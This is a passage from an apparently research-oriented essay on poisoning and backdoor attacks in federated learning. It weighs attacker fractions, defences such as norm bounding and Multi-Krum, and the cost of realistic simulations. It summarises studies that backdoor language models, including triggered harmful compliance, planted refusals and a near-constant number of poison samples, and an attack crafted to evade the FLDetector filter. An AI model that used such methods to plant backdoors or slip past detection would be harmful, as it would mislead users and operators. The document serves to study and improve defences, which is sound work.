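| Sun and colleagues | 3,383 | 30 | 0.33% | Success declines below 1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 200 to 80,000 | 10 to 100 | 0.5% | Backdoor takes hold gradually |
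| Zhang and colleagues, *Neurotoxin* | 8,000 | 100 | 0.05% of all updates, 1% during the attack | Above 50% for 154 rounds afterwards |
| Yoo and Kwak | 100 | 10 | 0.1%, simulated by spacing out attacks | Over 90% on the easier task |
| Lai and colleagues | 3,400 and 5,600 | 34 and 56 | 0.1% | At 0.5%, over 70% for 15% of honest clients |

The only backdoor that succeeded with 0.01 per cent of clients malicious dates from 2018, against a server that accepted updates of any length. None of these experiments combines that fraction with Gboard's cohort of 6,500, its cap on update length and the noise it needs for privacy. Sun and colleagues and the Neurotoxin study deliberately added less noise than privacy requires, so Gboard may be better protected than their results suggest.

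Dao and colleagues selected clients at random, but 10 per cent of the clients were malicious. Norm bounding affected two kinds of attack very differently. When the attackers took part in only one round and scaled up their updates, it cut backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 99.4 per cent to zero. When they attacked without scaling each time the server selected them over 300 rounds, it cut backdoor accuracy only from 58 to 49 per cent. On handwritten characters, it made no useful difference to an edge-case backdoor, which reached 94 per cent. Norm bounding removes the advantage of a single huge update, but an attacker with enough clients can still plant a backdoor through repeated, unscaled updates.

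They also found that some triggers work before any poisoning. One attack, IBA, uses a trigger designed to exploit patterns the model already associates with the target class. On CIFAR-10, this trigger succeeded up to 60 per cent of the time before the malicious clients had sent anything. If a study reports only the final success rate, readers would attribute to the malicious clients an effect that an attacker could get without them.

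Other recent studies use even less realistic fractions. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested 10, 15 and 25 per cent and describes the attack as reliable "even with as few as 10% attackers". In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model mistake one whole class of industrial images for another, with 40 per cent of the 20 clients malicious. This attack resembles the sevens more than the rare phrases, because honest clients have many examples of the class under attack.

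*DOPA* (2025) reports a backdoor planted by a single client that takes part only occasionally. That is closer to what an attacker could achieve on phones, but one client may be 1 per cent of the clients in a small simulation or a millionth of those in a production system.

A backdoor can fail even when a large share of clients holds poisoned data, if most of the data on each of those clients is clean. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) studied language models trained to follow instructions. When a tenth of the data on each affected client was poisoned, the backdoor worked less than 1 per cent of the time with 10 per cent of clients affected, and more than 60 per cent of the time with 40 per cent affected.

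### Which attack is likelier?

Shejwalkar and colleagues give three reasons for studying untargeted attacks first. These attacks affect every user and every input, and a small loss of accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time. They are also harder to construct than backdoors and less studied under production conditions.

The first reason is strong if we care about total harm. A five-point loss across a billion phones probably does more damage than a wrong suggestion after one rare phrase. But attackers choose attacks for what they gain, and few people gain from slightly worse autocomplete. A backdoor can advertise a product, let spam through or damage a reputation. Zhang and colleagues imagine a company that installs altered software on its employees' work phones, so that the keyboard suggests an accusation of theft after a competitor's name. The company already owns those phones, so it would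 not have to break into anyone else's.

Sun and colleagues concluded the opposite, that untargeted attacks are easier to detect because they lower overall performance. The two views are compatible, since a large drop in performance is obvious while a small one can look like a limit of the model. A backdoor can be even harder to notice because it need not lower average accuracy at all, which is why *CARVY-FL* (2026) takes backdoors as its main threat. A company's tests before release would reveal a backdoor only if they happened to include the trigger.

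Users may later notice a backdoor's effects, though. If a keyboard suggests insults or keeps suggesting one brand, someone will probably report it, and the company can block that suggestion without finding the malicious clients. An attack on a spam filter or recommender is harder to notice because users do not see what the system would otherwise have shown them.

The third reason explains why untargeted attacks interest researchers, but it doesn't make attackers more likely to choose them. If untargeted attacks are harder to carry out and earn less, most attackers would choose a backdoor. The main exception is a company that wants a rival's product to get worse.

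## Do small experiments overstate the attacker's leverage?

Small experiments overstate what a few attackers could do to a very large system, mainly because they have too few clients to represent rare attackers. In a simulation with 100 clients, the smallest attack involves one client, or 1 per cent of the population, which is 100 times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning and ten times their maximum for data poisoning. If the server selects ten clients per round, a malicious client also supplies a tenth of every average it joins, while a phone in a Gboard round supplies 1/6,500.

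Most experiments go far beyond this minimum. If 20 per cent of clients are malicious for 500 rounds and the server limits each update to length L, the attackers can push the model by up to 500 × 0.2 × L = 100 L. In a production run of 3,000 rounds with 0.01 per cent of clients malicious, they can push it by at most 0.3 L, about 330 times less.

Dividing the simulated damage by 330 would not give a reliable forecast for production, because damage may not be proportional to the attacker's push. If it were, a loss of 50 points in the simulation would become 0.15 points in production. Honest clients might instead correct such a small push completely, or hardly correct it at all if it plants a backdoor on inputs they never see.

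Experiments can also use a small or simple model, dataset or training method, and not all of these simplifications overstate the attacker's leverage. Easy data tends to make attacks look less damaging than they are, while slow training tends to make them look more damaging. Much less is known about the effect of model size.

### A test with 342,477 clients

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers that propose defences against poisoning. Only 24 per cent tested the cross-device setting. About 30 per cent used only MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and about 40 per cent trained with FedSGD, which converges slowly. About 40 per cent tested their defence only against simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr worked on both this survey and the earlier critique, so the survey does not independently confirm it.

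To show what happens at a larger scale, Khan and colleagues trained a model on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The dataset has about 136 million examples from 342,477 users, and each user was treated as a client. The server selected 50 clients per round for 1,500 rounds and combined their updates by plain averaging. The model was a small recurrent network with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The malicious clients used the attack by Fang and colleagues, which pushes every parameter against the direction of the average honest update.

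The attack did significant damage when 20 per cent of clients were malicious, but had no effect when less than 2 per cent were. Khan and colleagues also write that plain averaging withstood the attack below 5 per cent, but the 2 per cent figure is safer because the attack had no effect below it according to both statements. Two per cent of this population is about 6,800 people's devices, so the result suggests that an attacker would need to control thousands of devices.

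However, the test is better evidence about this attack than about plain averaging. When 2 per cent of clients are malicious, a cohort of 50 contains one malicious client on average, and about 64 per cent of rounds contain at least one. Blanchard and colleagues proved that, under plain averaging, a single malicious client can take over a round by sending a large enough update. If the malicious clients in this test did no damage, their updates must have been too small. Khan and colleagues themselves note that the 2022 study found some damage under plain averaging with only 0.01 per cent of clients malicious.

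The server also applied the average in an unusual way, using Adam, a training method that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large recent steps have been. A gigantic update therefore can't move the model very far at once. It would probably do its damage instead by making the estimate so large that the model almost stops learning. Khan and colleagues did not try such an attack, or a backdoor, in this test. Their result is good evidence that one well-known attack weakens when attackers are rare, but it doesn't justify their broader claim that plain averaging is robust at this scale.

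### "Practical" settings with 100 clients

Chen and colleagues criticised experiments that place attackers in every round. They also compared six backdoor attacks under "ideal" conditions and under "practical" ones, where clients differ more in their data, computing power and connections. The tasks cover photographs, handwritten characters, film reviews, news articles, shopping records and hospital records.

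Even the practical setting has only 100 clients, 1 to 10 per cent of them malicious, and selects ten per round. The ideal setting uses the same numbers, so comparing the two can't show how much small populations exaggerate the threat.

It does measure how far an attack depends on clients being alike. Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets in the ideal setting, but results varied widely in the practical one. On the hospital records, a backdoor on rare inputs kept working at every share of malicious clients, while three other attacks stayed much weaker. On the shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate at a single share of malicious clients, but normal accuracy also collapsed at that share, which an operator would notice. Several attacks remained strong on photographs, film reviews and news.

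Chen and colleagues scored each attack by its average success over the last tenth of training and recorded how much that success fluctuated. This is a better measure than success in the final round, which may fall on a brief peak. They also found that adding malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. They take this as a sign that attacks are unreliable under realistic conditions, though some of the inconsistency may be random variation between runs.

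The weak result for model replacement, one of the six attacks Chen and colleagues compare, needs some caution. The attack depends on scaled-up updates, which they rule out as impractical. If they ran it without scaling, its failure was to be expected, because averaging shrinks an unscaled update to a tenth of its size. It is hard to tell whether they did, because they do not list the scaling factors, triggers or amounts of poisoned data for each attack. They also left out their results for untargeted attacks, so the comparison does not test the 2022 study's main claim.

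### Slow training

Slow training gives attackers more rounds to do harm. Khan and colleagues compare two experiments on MNIST with the same attack. An earlier study trained with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, and the attack lowered accuracy from 96 to 81 per cent. When they switched to federated averaging and tuned it carefully, the model reached 98 per cent within 50 rounds, and the attack lowered accuracy only to 96 per cent. Changing the training method alone therefore cut the accuracy loss from 15 points to 2.

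Seven of the eight model poisoning attacks that Zhang and colleagues list in the FLPoison benchmark were originally built for FedSGD, the slower method. Production systems mostly use federated averaging, so this part of the critique seems right.

Still, 50 rounds is not typical of production either. Google's Gboard keyboard models train for hundreds or thousands of rounds, partly because the noise that protects privacy slows learning. A run that long gives an attacker plenty of time, even though each client trains efficiently. Experiments that run FedSGD for 2,000 rounds exaggerate how slowly a digit classifier learns, but they are closer to Gboard in length.

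### Easy data

Easy data, by contrast, can make a system look safer than it is. Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with 20 per cent of clients malicious. On MNIST, accuracy fell by less than 1 point with federated averaging, so a test on that dataset alone would have suggested that the trimmed mean works. The loss was greater on other datasets, reaching 50 points on CIFAR-10. The 98 and 96 per cent quoted above imply a loss of 2 points on MNIST, so the paper isn't fully consistent, but the contrast with CIFAR-10 is large either way.

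MNIST digits are so easy to tell apart that a model can still classify them despite a good deal of interference. Honest updates also resemble one another closely, which makes malicious ones easier to spot. Khan and colleagues showed this with FLDetector, a defence that predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates deviate too far from the prediction. It caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST, where each client has a different person's handwriting.

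Uneven data has a similar effect within a single dataset. With the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy from about 88 to 80 per cent when clients' data was moderately uneven. When the data was very uneven, the attack lowered accuracy from 86 to 59 per cent, and a stronger attack lowered it to 51. Honest updates differed more from each other, so malicious ones were harder to distinguish from them. About half of the surveyed defence papers gave all clients similar data, which probably made their defences look more effective than they would be with uneven data.

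Chen and colleagues' finding that uneven conditions made backdoors less reliable seems to contradict this, but their server had no defence. Uneven data can weaken an attack by making training less predictable, but it can also weaken a filter that has to tell honest clients from malicious ones. Which effect is larger will depend on the defence.

Khan and colleagues' evidence on easy data also comes from small simulations, with 20 of 100 clients malicious on most datasets and 60 of 300 on FEMNIST. It shows that a defence can fail on a harder task when attackers are common, but not that one attacker in ten thousand becomes dangerous on such a task.

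### Models with more parameters

Under norm bounding, the attackers' maximum total push depends on the malicious share, the number of rounds and the length limit, but not on the number of parameters. Model size can therefore matter only if it changes how large a push the model needs to learn the harmful behaviour.

Few federated experiments have varied the size of the model while keeping the attack the same. Wang and colleagues did so in 2020 with their backdoors on rare inputs. They varied the width of an image classifier and tested a recurrent tweet classifier with internal dimensions of 25, 50, 100 and 200. The larger models were easier to backdoor. In the tweet classifier, the backdoor was easy to insert at dimensions of 100 and above and harder below that. A larger network has more spare capacity to store an unusual rule alongside everything else it has learned.

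This suggests that small models understate the danger of backdoors. The smaller models were also worse at their normal task, so a company could not simply choose a small model as a defence. Even the largest of these networks is tiny compared with a modern language model, so the trend may not continue.

To retrain a language model in a federated system, researchers usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. In one set-up with a model of 6.7 billion parameters, clients train and send only about 17 million. That is less than twice the size of the largest Gboard models, so the updates to a large federated model may be fairly small.

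The number of trainable parameters may also affect backdoors. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) compares training settings for models with about eight billion parameters that answer medical and mental-health questions. Inserting a backdoor was noticeably harder with LoRA at rank 512 than at rank 1,024 (a higher rank adds more trainable parameters) or with full retraining. This fits Wang and colleagues' results, but the attacker in these experiments is the server itself. The experiments therefore measure a model's capacity to absorb a backdoor, not how many clients an attacker would need.

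### Attacks on federated language models

Recent experiments use much larger models but very few clients. The next table shows results without a defence. In the rows for *Revisiting Backdoor Threat*, the clients are honest, but some unknowingly hold poisoned data.

| Study | Model size | Clients per round | Malicious or affected clients | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* | 7 billion | 10 | 10%, with a tenth of their data poisoned | Under 1% |
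| Same study | 7 billion | 10 | All, with 2% of their data poisoned | Over 70% |
| *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* | 7 billion | 10 | 10% | 59% to 66% |
| *FedGraph* | 7 billion | 10 | Up to 40% | 7% to 92% |

In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), the attacker taught the model to refuse questions about a chosen group or topic, such as men, lawyers or the Democratic Party. Each client had 500 training examples, and training lasted 30 rounds. When 10 per cent of clients were malicious, the model refused 59 per cent of questions about the targets after data poisoning and 66 per cent after model poisoning. It refused fewer than 10 per cent of questions on other topics.

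These refusals may be unusually easy to plant, because safety training has already taught the model to refuse and the attacker only has to extend that behaviour to a new topic. The cohort is also very small, at ten clients per round. If 10 per cent of clients are malicious, a round includes one attacker on average, and each attacker has a tenth of the weight.

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested five backdoor attacks on three models of about seven billion parameters. All ten clients took part in each of the 20 rounds, and up to four of them were malicious. For attacks meant to make the model respond negatively after a trigger, the success rate under plain averaging ranged from 44 to 92 per cent on LLaMA, but only from 7 to 38 per cent on Mistral. These two models are nearly the same size, so other differences between models can matter a great deal. Some of the attacks mostly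 failed even with up to 40 per cent of clients malicious.

These results have problems too. In the tests that tried to make models answer harmful requests, the models were often about as likely to comply without the trigger as with it. For one attack on LLaMA, the rates were 44 and 48 per cent. The fine-tuning had apparently weakened the model's safety training in general, so most of the compliance was not due to a backdoor. The models also did badly at their ordinary task. Under plain averaging, their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was above 250,000. A good language model usually scores in the tens or lower, so no company would release these models.

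*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) concludes that federated language models are highly susceptible to malicious clients. This fairly describes small groups in which each client has a large weight. A company that fine-tuned a model across a million phones would be in a very different position, and no experiment in the table resembles that case.

Adding clients does not necessarily weaken an attack. *FedLSG* (2026) increased the number of clients from 20 to 50 and then 100 while keeping 60 per cent of them malicious. The backdoor succeeded more often with more clients, both with and without a defence. The paper attributes this to the more varied updates from a larger group, which make the poisoned ones harder to distinguish. The experiments used small models on network data and a malicious majority, but they suggest that adding clients dilutes an attack only if it lowers the malicious share.

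### Does the number of attackers matter, or their share?

Research on centralised training has challenged the habit of measuring poisoning in percentages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers also included poisoned documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

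The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035 per cent for the smallest. The team trained 72 models, including some with half or double the usual amount of text for their size, so the result doesn't depend on a few lucky runs.

The pattern also held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The attack's success depended heavily on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

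If this carried over to federated learning, the critics' argument would be much weaker, because a botnet of fixed size would be as dangerous to an app with a billion users as to one with a million. Whether it carries over depends on how the server uses the extra clients.

Under norm bounding, the attacker's largest total push is TML, where T is the number of rounds, M is the fraction of clients the attacker controls, and L is the limit on an update's length. If the attacker controls A of N clients, this equals TAL/N.

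If the number of rounds is fixed, doubling the population halves the attacker's push. Only the share A/N matters. But suppose the operator trains for longer when there are more clients, so that each client still contributes c times on average. With n clients per round, T = cN/n, and

largest total push = cAL/n

The formula no longer includes the population size, so the attacker's push depends on the number of malicious clients and the cohort size. The table shows what 100 malicious phones could do in each case.

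| Population | Cohort | Rounds | Expected malicious updates | Largest total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 L |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 L |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.01 L |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 L |

Centralised training resembles the second row. Adding clean text adds training steps, but each poisoned document keeps the same weight in its own step. Clean text that never mentions the trigger does little to undo what the model has learned about it. Google's keyboard training is closer to the last two rows, because it uses large cohorts for privacy and does not train for long enough to use every phone equally often.

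Real deployments can fall between these cases. An attacker with 100 hijacked phones could push Gboard's model for Portugal by about 0.064 L over its 530 rounds, and its model for Brazil by about 0.022 L over 3,600 rounds. The push is only about three times smaller in Brazil, although the population is 20 times larger.

The attacker's leverage also depends on the aggregation rule. Under plain averaging, it depends on whether the server ever selects a model poisoner, while under the median it depends on the share of malicious clients in each cohort.

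Souly and colleagues also found that the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when they packed many into the same training batch. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. In federated learning, a client may take hundreds of steps on its own poisoned data, but the server merges them into a single update. An attacker would probably gain more from appearing in many rounds than from putting a lot of poisoned data into one.

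The instruction-tuning experiments in the earlier table support the same conclusion. Poisoning 2 per cent of the data on all ten clients gave a success rate above 70 per cent, while twice as much poison, held by only four clients, gave a rate above 60 per cent. Poison therefore seems to be more effective when it is spread evenly. A likely reason is that a client with plenty of poisoned data soon learns the backdoor, and the rest of its poison adds little. Averaging then shrinks that client's contribution to a tenth.

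An attacker doesn't need to control any clients to spread poison in this way, so a ceiling on the share of hijacked phones doesn't limit the attack. In the study's scenario, someone publishes poisoned examples online, and honest organisations download them and train on them. The trigger can be as ordinary as the word "Firstly". Krum, which keeps only the most typical update, stopped the backdoor when fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. It failed when most of them did, because the poisoned updates had become the typical ones.

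None of this shows that 250 poisoned phones could backdoor Gboard, because Souly and colleagues studied centralised training, which has no client updates for a server to cap or average. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened their backdoors, and they did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows. But their result weakens the assumption that poisoning is harmless whenever the poisoned percentage is tiny, especially for triggers that honest clients never use.

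### Should researchers study the worst case?

Researchers who give the attacker 20 per cent of clients can reply that security research should assume the worst. Attackers find ways around limits that once seemed firm, and nobody outside the companies knows how many clients attackers control today. Souly and colleagues make a related argument for publishing their attack, saying that defenders who know about it can inspect their data and models and won't be caught out by something they had believed impossible.

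For some systems, it isn't pessimistic to assume that an attacker controls 20 per cent of participants. In a consortium of five hospitals, that is a single member. Khan and colleagues accept this and "do not dismiss the significance of small-scale experiments", because learning between organisations is common.

The worst-case argument supports claims about defences much better than claims about attacks. An attacker with 20 per cent of clients can tell most of them to behave honestly, so its best attack is at least as harmful as the best attack with 0.01 per cent. A defence that withstands the best attack at 20 per cent should therefore also be safe at 0.01 per cent, if the rest of the system is the same. But an attack that succeeds with 20 per cent of clients may be useless with 0.01 per cent, so its success doesn't show that a large production system is in danger.

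Testing a defence against a high share of malicious clients does not make up for using a weak attack, and researchers often fail to find the best one. FLDetector looked perfect on MNIST until Khan and colleagues designed an attack against it. Their malicious clients worked out the update FLDetector would predict for them and stayed within its usual margin of error. At least some malicious clients escaped detection in all but one of the settings tested, and FLDetector also expelled honest clients in many cases.

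Preparing for the worst case also has drawbacks. Many filters need access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides, and some reject updates from honest people with unusual data. A keyboard maker that gave up secure aggregation to guard against an attack by 20 per cent of its users would accept a definite loss of privacy, even though such an attack would require hundreds of millions of phones.

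A more useful worst case would keep the limits that are hard for an attacker to change, such as the population size and the share of clients an attacker could plausibly control, and favour the attacker as much as possible in everything else. The attacker could know the aggregation rule, coordinate its clients and choose the rarest trigger. Khan and colleagues' Stack Overflow test uses a suitable population but tries only one attack. Most attack papers test inventive attacks on far too few clients.

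## What does it cost to test tiny attacker fractions on large models?

None of the experiments described so far combines a large model and a huge population with a tiny attacker fraction. A single such run is practical. With a billion parameters and 50 clients per round, it takes about five hours on one modern accelerator (a processor built for machine learning, such as a GPU). Using more clients per round takes much more compute, and so does repeating the run. Repetition is needed because, when the attacker holds one client in ten thousand, the server selects malicious clients so rarely that a handful of runs can easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

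### The cost of one run

The computation for a run is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × rounds × clients per round × tokens per client

The factor of 6 is a rule of thumb for networks that use every parameter on every token. For each token, each parameter needs two operations to make the prediction, two to pass the error back through the network, and two to calculate how the parameter should change.

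The Stack Overflow data that Khan and colleagues used has a realistic amount of text per client, averaging about 397 sentences, or about 8,000 tokens at 20 tokens per sentence. Their schedule of 1,500 rounds with 50 clients each selects clients 75,000 times, so the model trains on 600 million tokens. For a billion-parameter model, that takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. An accelerator that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second finishes in 18,000 seconds, or five hours.

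| | 50 clients per round | 5,000 clients per round |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 5 hours | 500 hours |
| 500 runs | 2,500 hours | 250,000 hours |
| 500 runs at an assumed $2 per hour | $5,000 | $500,000 |

Even a modest study takes 500 runs if it tests five attacks against five defences at four attacker fractions and repeats each combination five times. A university group could probably run all of them with cohorts of 50, but with cohorts of 5,000 they would occupy a hundred accelerators for three and a half months.

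### Measured times

Real simulations are slower than the formula predicts. *FedJAX* (Ro, Suresh and Wu, 2021) reports that the same schedule took 127 minutes on one V100 GPU, with a small recurrent model on Stack Overflow. Training took about 108 of those minutes. The layer sizes listed for this model in *Federated Hypergradient Descent* (2022) add up to 4.05 million parameters, so the formula predicts 73 seconds at the speed assumed above. Training took about 90 times as long. The V100 is an older chip, and a model this small can't use a GPU's full capacity.

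A billion-parameter model would use the hardware better, but five hours is still a minimum. At the assumed speed, each client takes only a quarter of a second, so even short delays for loading data or resetting the model would add noticeably to the total. Khan and colleagues' clients also train on 16 sentences at a time, so the accelerator would have to read and rewrite a billion parameters after every 320 tokens, which could plausibly double the time.

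Running time also depends on the software. In *pfl-research*, Granqvist, Song and colleagues (2024) ran one small CIFAR-10 experiment on several simulators. It took 4 minutes on Apple's pfl-research, which they built, 29 minutes on Flower, and about five hours on FedScale, the slowest. The next table adds a measurement from *FLUTE* (2022), which describes Microsoft's simulator.

| Source | Task and model | Clients trained | Hardware | Time |
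|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ro and colleagues | Stack Overflow, 4 million parameters | 1,500 rounds of 50 | One V100 | 127 minutes |
| Granqvist and colleagues | Stack Overflow, 2 million parameters | 2,000 rounds of 400 | One GPU | 3 hours |
| *FLUTE* | Reddit, small recurrent model | One round of 5,000 | Three A6000s | 111 seconds |

The second run trained more than ten times as many clients as the first in less than twice the time, partly because it used at most 64 sentences from each user. In the FLUTE test, time grew in proportion to the number of clients, up to 50,000 per round. At that rate, even with a small model, 1,500 rounds of 5,000 clients would take 46 hours, and a grid of 500 such runs would occupy the three GPUs for more than two and a half years.

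*Pollen* (Sani, de Gusmão and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator designed for large cohorts. In its largest speech recognition test, with 2,000 clients per round, the simulator took two weeks, while its fastest competitor took two months. Even with this simulator, the GPUs were active only 7 to 62 per cent of the time, depending on the chip and the task.

Researchers have simulated federated training of large models without attackers. In *DrJAX*, Rush, Charles and colleagues (2024) trained a billion-parameter model on 512 groups of data per round, using 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, and an eight-billion-parameter model on 128 groups per round. Granqvist and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama over 1,000 rounds of 100 clients. Large populations are also feasible to simulate. The experiments in *Flower* (2020) drew on 15 million simulated users with two V100s, but trained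 only the classifier of a small language model.

The poisoning experiments described earlier use models of up to about seven billion parameters, but only ten clients per round. A run of thirty rounds therefore has 300 client slots. If 0.01 per cent of clients were malicious and the server selected clients at random, 97 per cent of such runs would contain no attack. Small populations are also normal in federated learning research outside security. Granqvist and colleagues reviewed 162 papers with simulations from three recent machine-learning conferences. Of these, 142 gave results for 100 clients or fewer, and only six went above 1,000.

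### Why rare attackers require many runs

If clients are selected at random and M is 0.01 per cent, an average of 7.5 of the 75,000 client slots in the example go to malicious clients. The standard deviation is the square root of 7.5, or about 2.7, which is 37 per cent of the average, so one run may easily contain four malicious updates and the next eleven. When M is 0.001 per cent, the average is 0.75, and 47 per cent of runs contain no malicious updates.

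| Attacker fraction, M | Malicious selections per run | Spread | Runs with no attack | Runs needed for ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 750 | 4% | practically none | 1 |
| 0.1% | 75 | 12% | practically none | 6 |
| 0.01% | 7.5 | 37% | 0.06% | 52 |
| 0.001% | 0.75 | 115% | 47% | 513 |

The last column gives the number of runs that would narrow a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average damage to within a tenth of its value. It assumes that damage is proportional to the number of malicious selections and that nothing else varies. If λ is the average number of selections per run and R is the number of runs, the relative margin of error is

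1.96 / √(R·λ)

A margin of 10 per cent therefore requires a total of about 384 malicious selections across all runs. Five repeats of each experiment are far too few for the smallest fractions. If the researchers followed the last column for each of the 25 pairs of attack and defence, they would need about 14,300 runs and 71,500 accelerator-hours instead of 2,500. The smallest fraction alone would account for nine-tenths of the larger total.

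Larger cohorts do not reduce the total hours. With 5,000 clients per round and M at 0.01 per cent, one run selects malicious clients 750 times, but it takes 500 hours, compared with 260 for the 52 smaller runs combined.

Confidence intervals also become misleading when many runs contain no attack. Suppose M is 0.001 per cent and a run loses 10 points of accuracy if it selects any malicious clients. The true average loss is 5.3 points, but there is an 11 per cent chance that three runs would all contain no attack, and a researcher would then report that the system is unharmed. If two of five runs contain an attack, the average loss is 4 points and the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about −3 to 11, which includes the possibility that the attack improves the model. It would be better to report the chance of an attack, which can be found without an experiment, separately from the damage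 when one occurs.

A few runs without a failure are also weak evidence that failures are rare. If none of five runs collapses, the true chance of collapse could still be as high as 45 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below 1 per cent takes 299 runs without a collapse.

Training also varies for reasons unrelated to the attacker. In *BlazeFL*, Azuma and Nishio (2026) repeated a CIFAR-10 experiment ten times in Flower. Final accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, or 0.18 when they fixed the random seed. Some variation remains with a fixed seed partly because simulated clients finish in a different order each time, which changes the rounding error when the computer adds their updates. If attacked and clean runs both had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, a researcher would need about 48 pairs of runs to measure attack impact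 to within half a point. The *BlazeFL* runs lasted only five rounds, so the figures for a full training run may differ.

### Memory

For a model with a billion four-byte parameters, averaging updates requires storing a running total of 4 gigabytes. A rule that compares 5,000 updates has to store all of them, which takes 20 terabytes, the combined memory of 250 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each.

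For Multi-Krum, memory is a bigger obstacle than computation. Comparing every pair of updates takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per round, roughly a tenth of what the clients' training takes. The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so a simulator could store the updates on disk and process a slice of parameters at a time. But reading 20 terabytes of updates at 10 gigabytes per second takes 33 minutes per round, or 833 hours over 1,500 rounds, which is longer than the training itself.

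Existing simulators run into this problem with much smaller models. In Sani and colleagues' tests, FedScale could not finish one round of 10,000 clients on an image task because it could not aggregate all the client models. At 26 megabytes each, 10,000 models take about 265 gigabytes. Pollen reduces the load by having each machine combine its own clients' updates and send on a single result. This works only for aggregation rules that allow partial sums, such as norm bounding, and not for the median or Multi-Krum.

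Defences that use clients' past behaviour need even more storage because they keep updates from earlier rounds. Khan and colleagues needed about 200 gigabytes to save the updates from one experiment on handwritten digits.

### Replaying clean runs

The safest way to save computation is to avoid repeating training that no attacker has touched. An attacked run is identical to a clean run with the same random choices until the server first selects a malicious client. A researcher can therefore train a few clean models, save copies along the way, and start each attacked run from the last copy saved before its first malicious update. If the server never selects a malicious client during a run, the researcher can reuse the clean run's result.

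When M is 0.001 per cent, this leaves about 30 per cent of the original computation, plus the computation for the clean runs. When M is 0.0001 per cent, it leaves 4 per cent. When M is 0.01 per cent, it saves only 13 per cent, because the first attack usually comes early.

To branch many attacks from one clean run, a simulator must be able to repeat that run exactly. Azuma and Nishio repeated a run ten times in their simulator, with 32 clients training in parallel, and the shared model was identical to the last bit after every round. They tested this on one machine at a time and without attackers, so using replay for poisoning experiments is still a proposal. Replay adds no approximation to any individual run, but hundreds of attacks branched from five clean runs still represent only five random starting points.

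### Weighting runs by their probability

Researchers can also decide in advance how many malicious selections each run contains, then weight the results by how often that number would occur:

expected damage = P(1)·D(1) + P(2)·D(2) + P(3)·D(3) + …

Here P(k) is the chance of k malicious selections in a run and D(k) is the average damage they cause. When M is 0.001 per cent, 35 per cent of runs contain one malicious selection, 13 per cent contain two, 3 per cent contain three and fewer than 1 per cent contain more. Twenty runs each with one, two and three malicious selections would take at most 300 hours in total, compared with about 2,600 hours for the 513 ordinary runs. The precision of the result depends on how much the damage varies with the timing of the attack.

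The same 60 runs also work for smaller fractions, because only the weights change. If hijacked phones are selected ten times as often as honest ones, the researcher can recalculate the weights without more training, as long as hijacked phones are still rarely selected more than three times in a run. Statisticians have long used this method, called stratified sampling, and it introduces no bias if the attacks fall in random rounds and the probabilities are right. Its use for federated poisoning is best treated as a proposal.

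Simulating only the attacked rounds, without the honest rounds between them, is riskier. Honest clients repair some of the damage, so adding up the immediate effect of each attack would usually overstate the total. Under plain averaging the sum can be absurd, because once one enormous update has ruined the model, a second can't make it much worse. Researchers can use this shortcut to measure how far one malicious update moves the model, but they need to simulate the honest rounds to find out how long the effect lasts.

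### Starting from a trained model

Running only the last 150 of 1,500 rounds would shorten a run from five hours to half an hour, but it can bias the result in either direction, depending on the attack. A backdoor planted near the end has had little time to fade, so the short test may overstate its effect. An attack that slowly pushes the model in one direction has only a tenth of the usual time to build up, so the test would understate its effect.

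Companies often start federated training from a pretrained model. In one of the *FLUTE* experiments, a model pretrained on news text predicted 9.8 per cent of next words on Reddit correctly, and federated training raised that to 22.7 per cent. A test that starts from the same pretrained model as the real system and runs every federated round is not biased by its starting point. Researchers could check a shortened test by comparing it with full attacked runs on a small model, where both take little compute.

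### Small cohorts in place of large ones

Reducing the cohort from 5,000 to 50 cuts the computation a hundredfold. Granqvist and colleagues use a similar shortcut to study the noise that protects privacy. They train with a small cohort and scale the noise down to the level a larger cohort would have. On CIFAR-10, they found that 100 clients with a tenth of the noise could stand in for 1,000.

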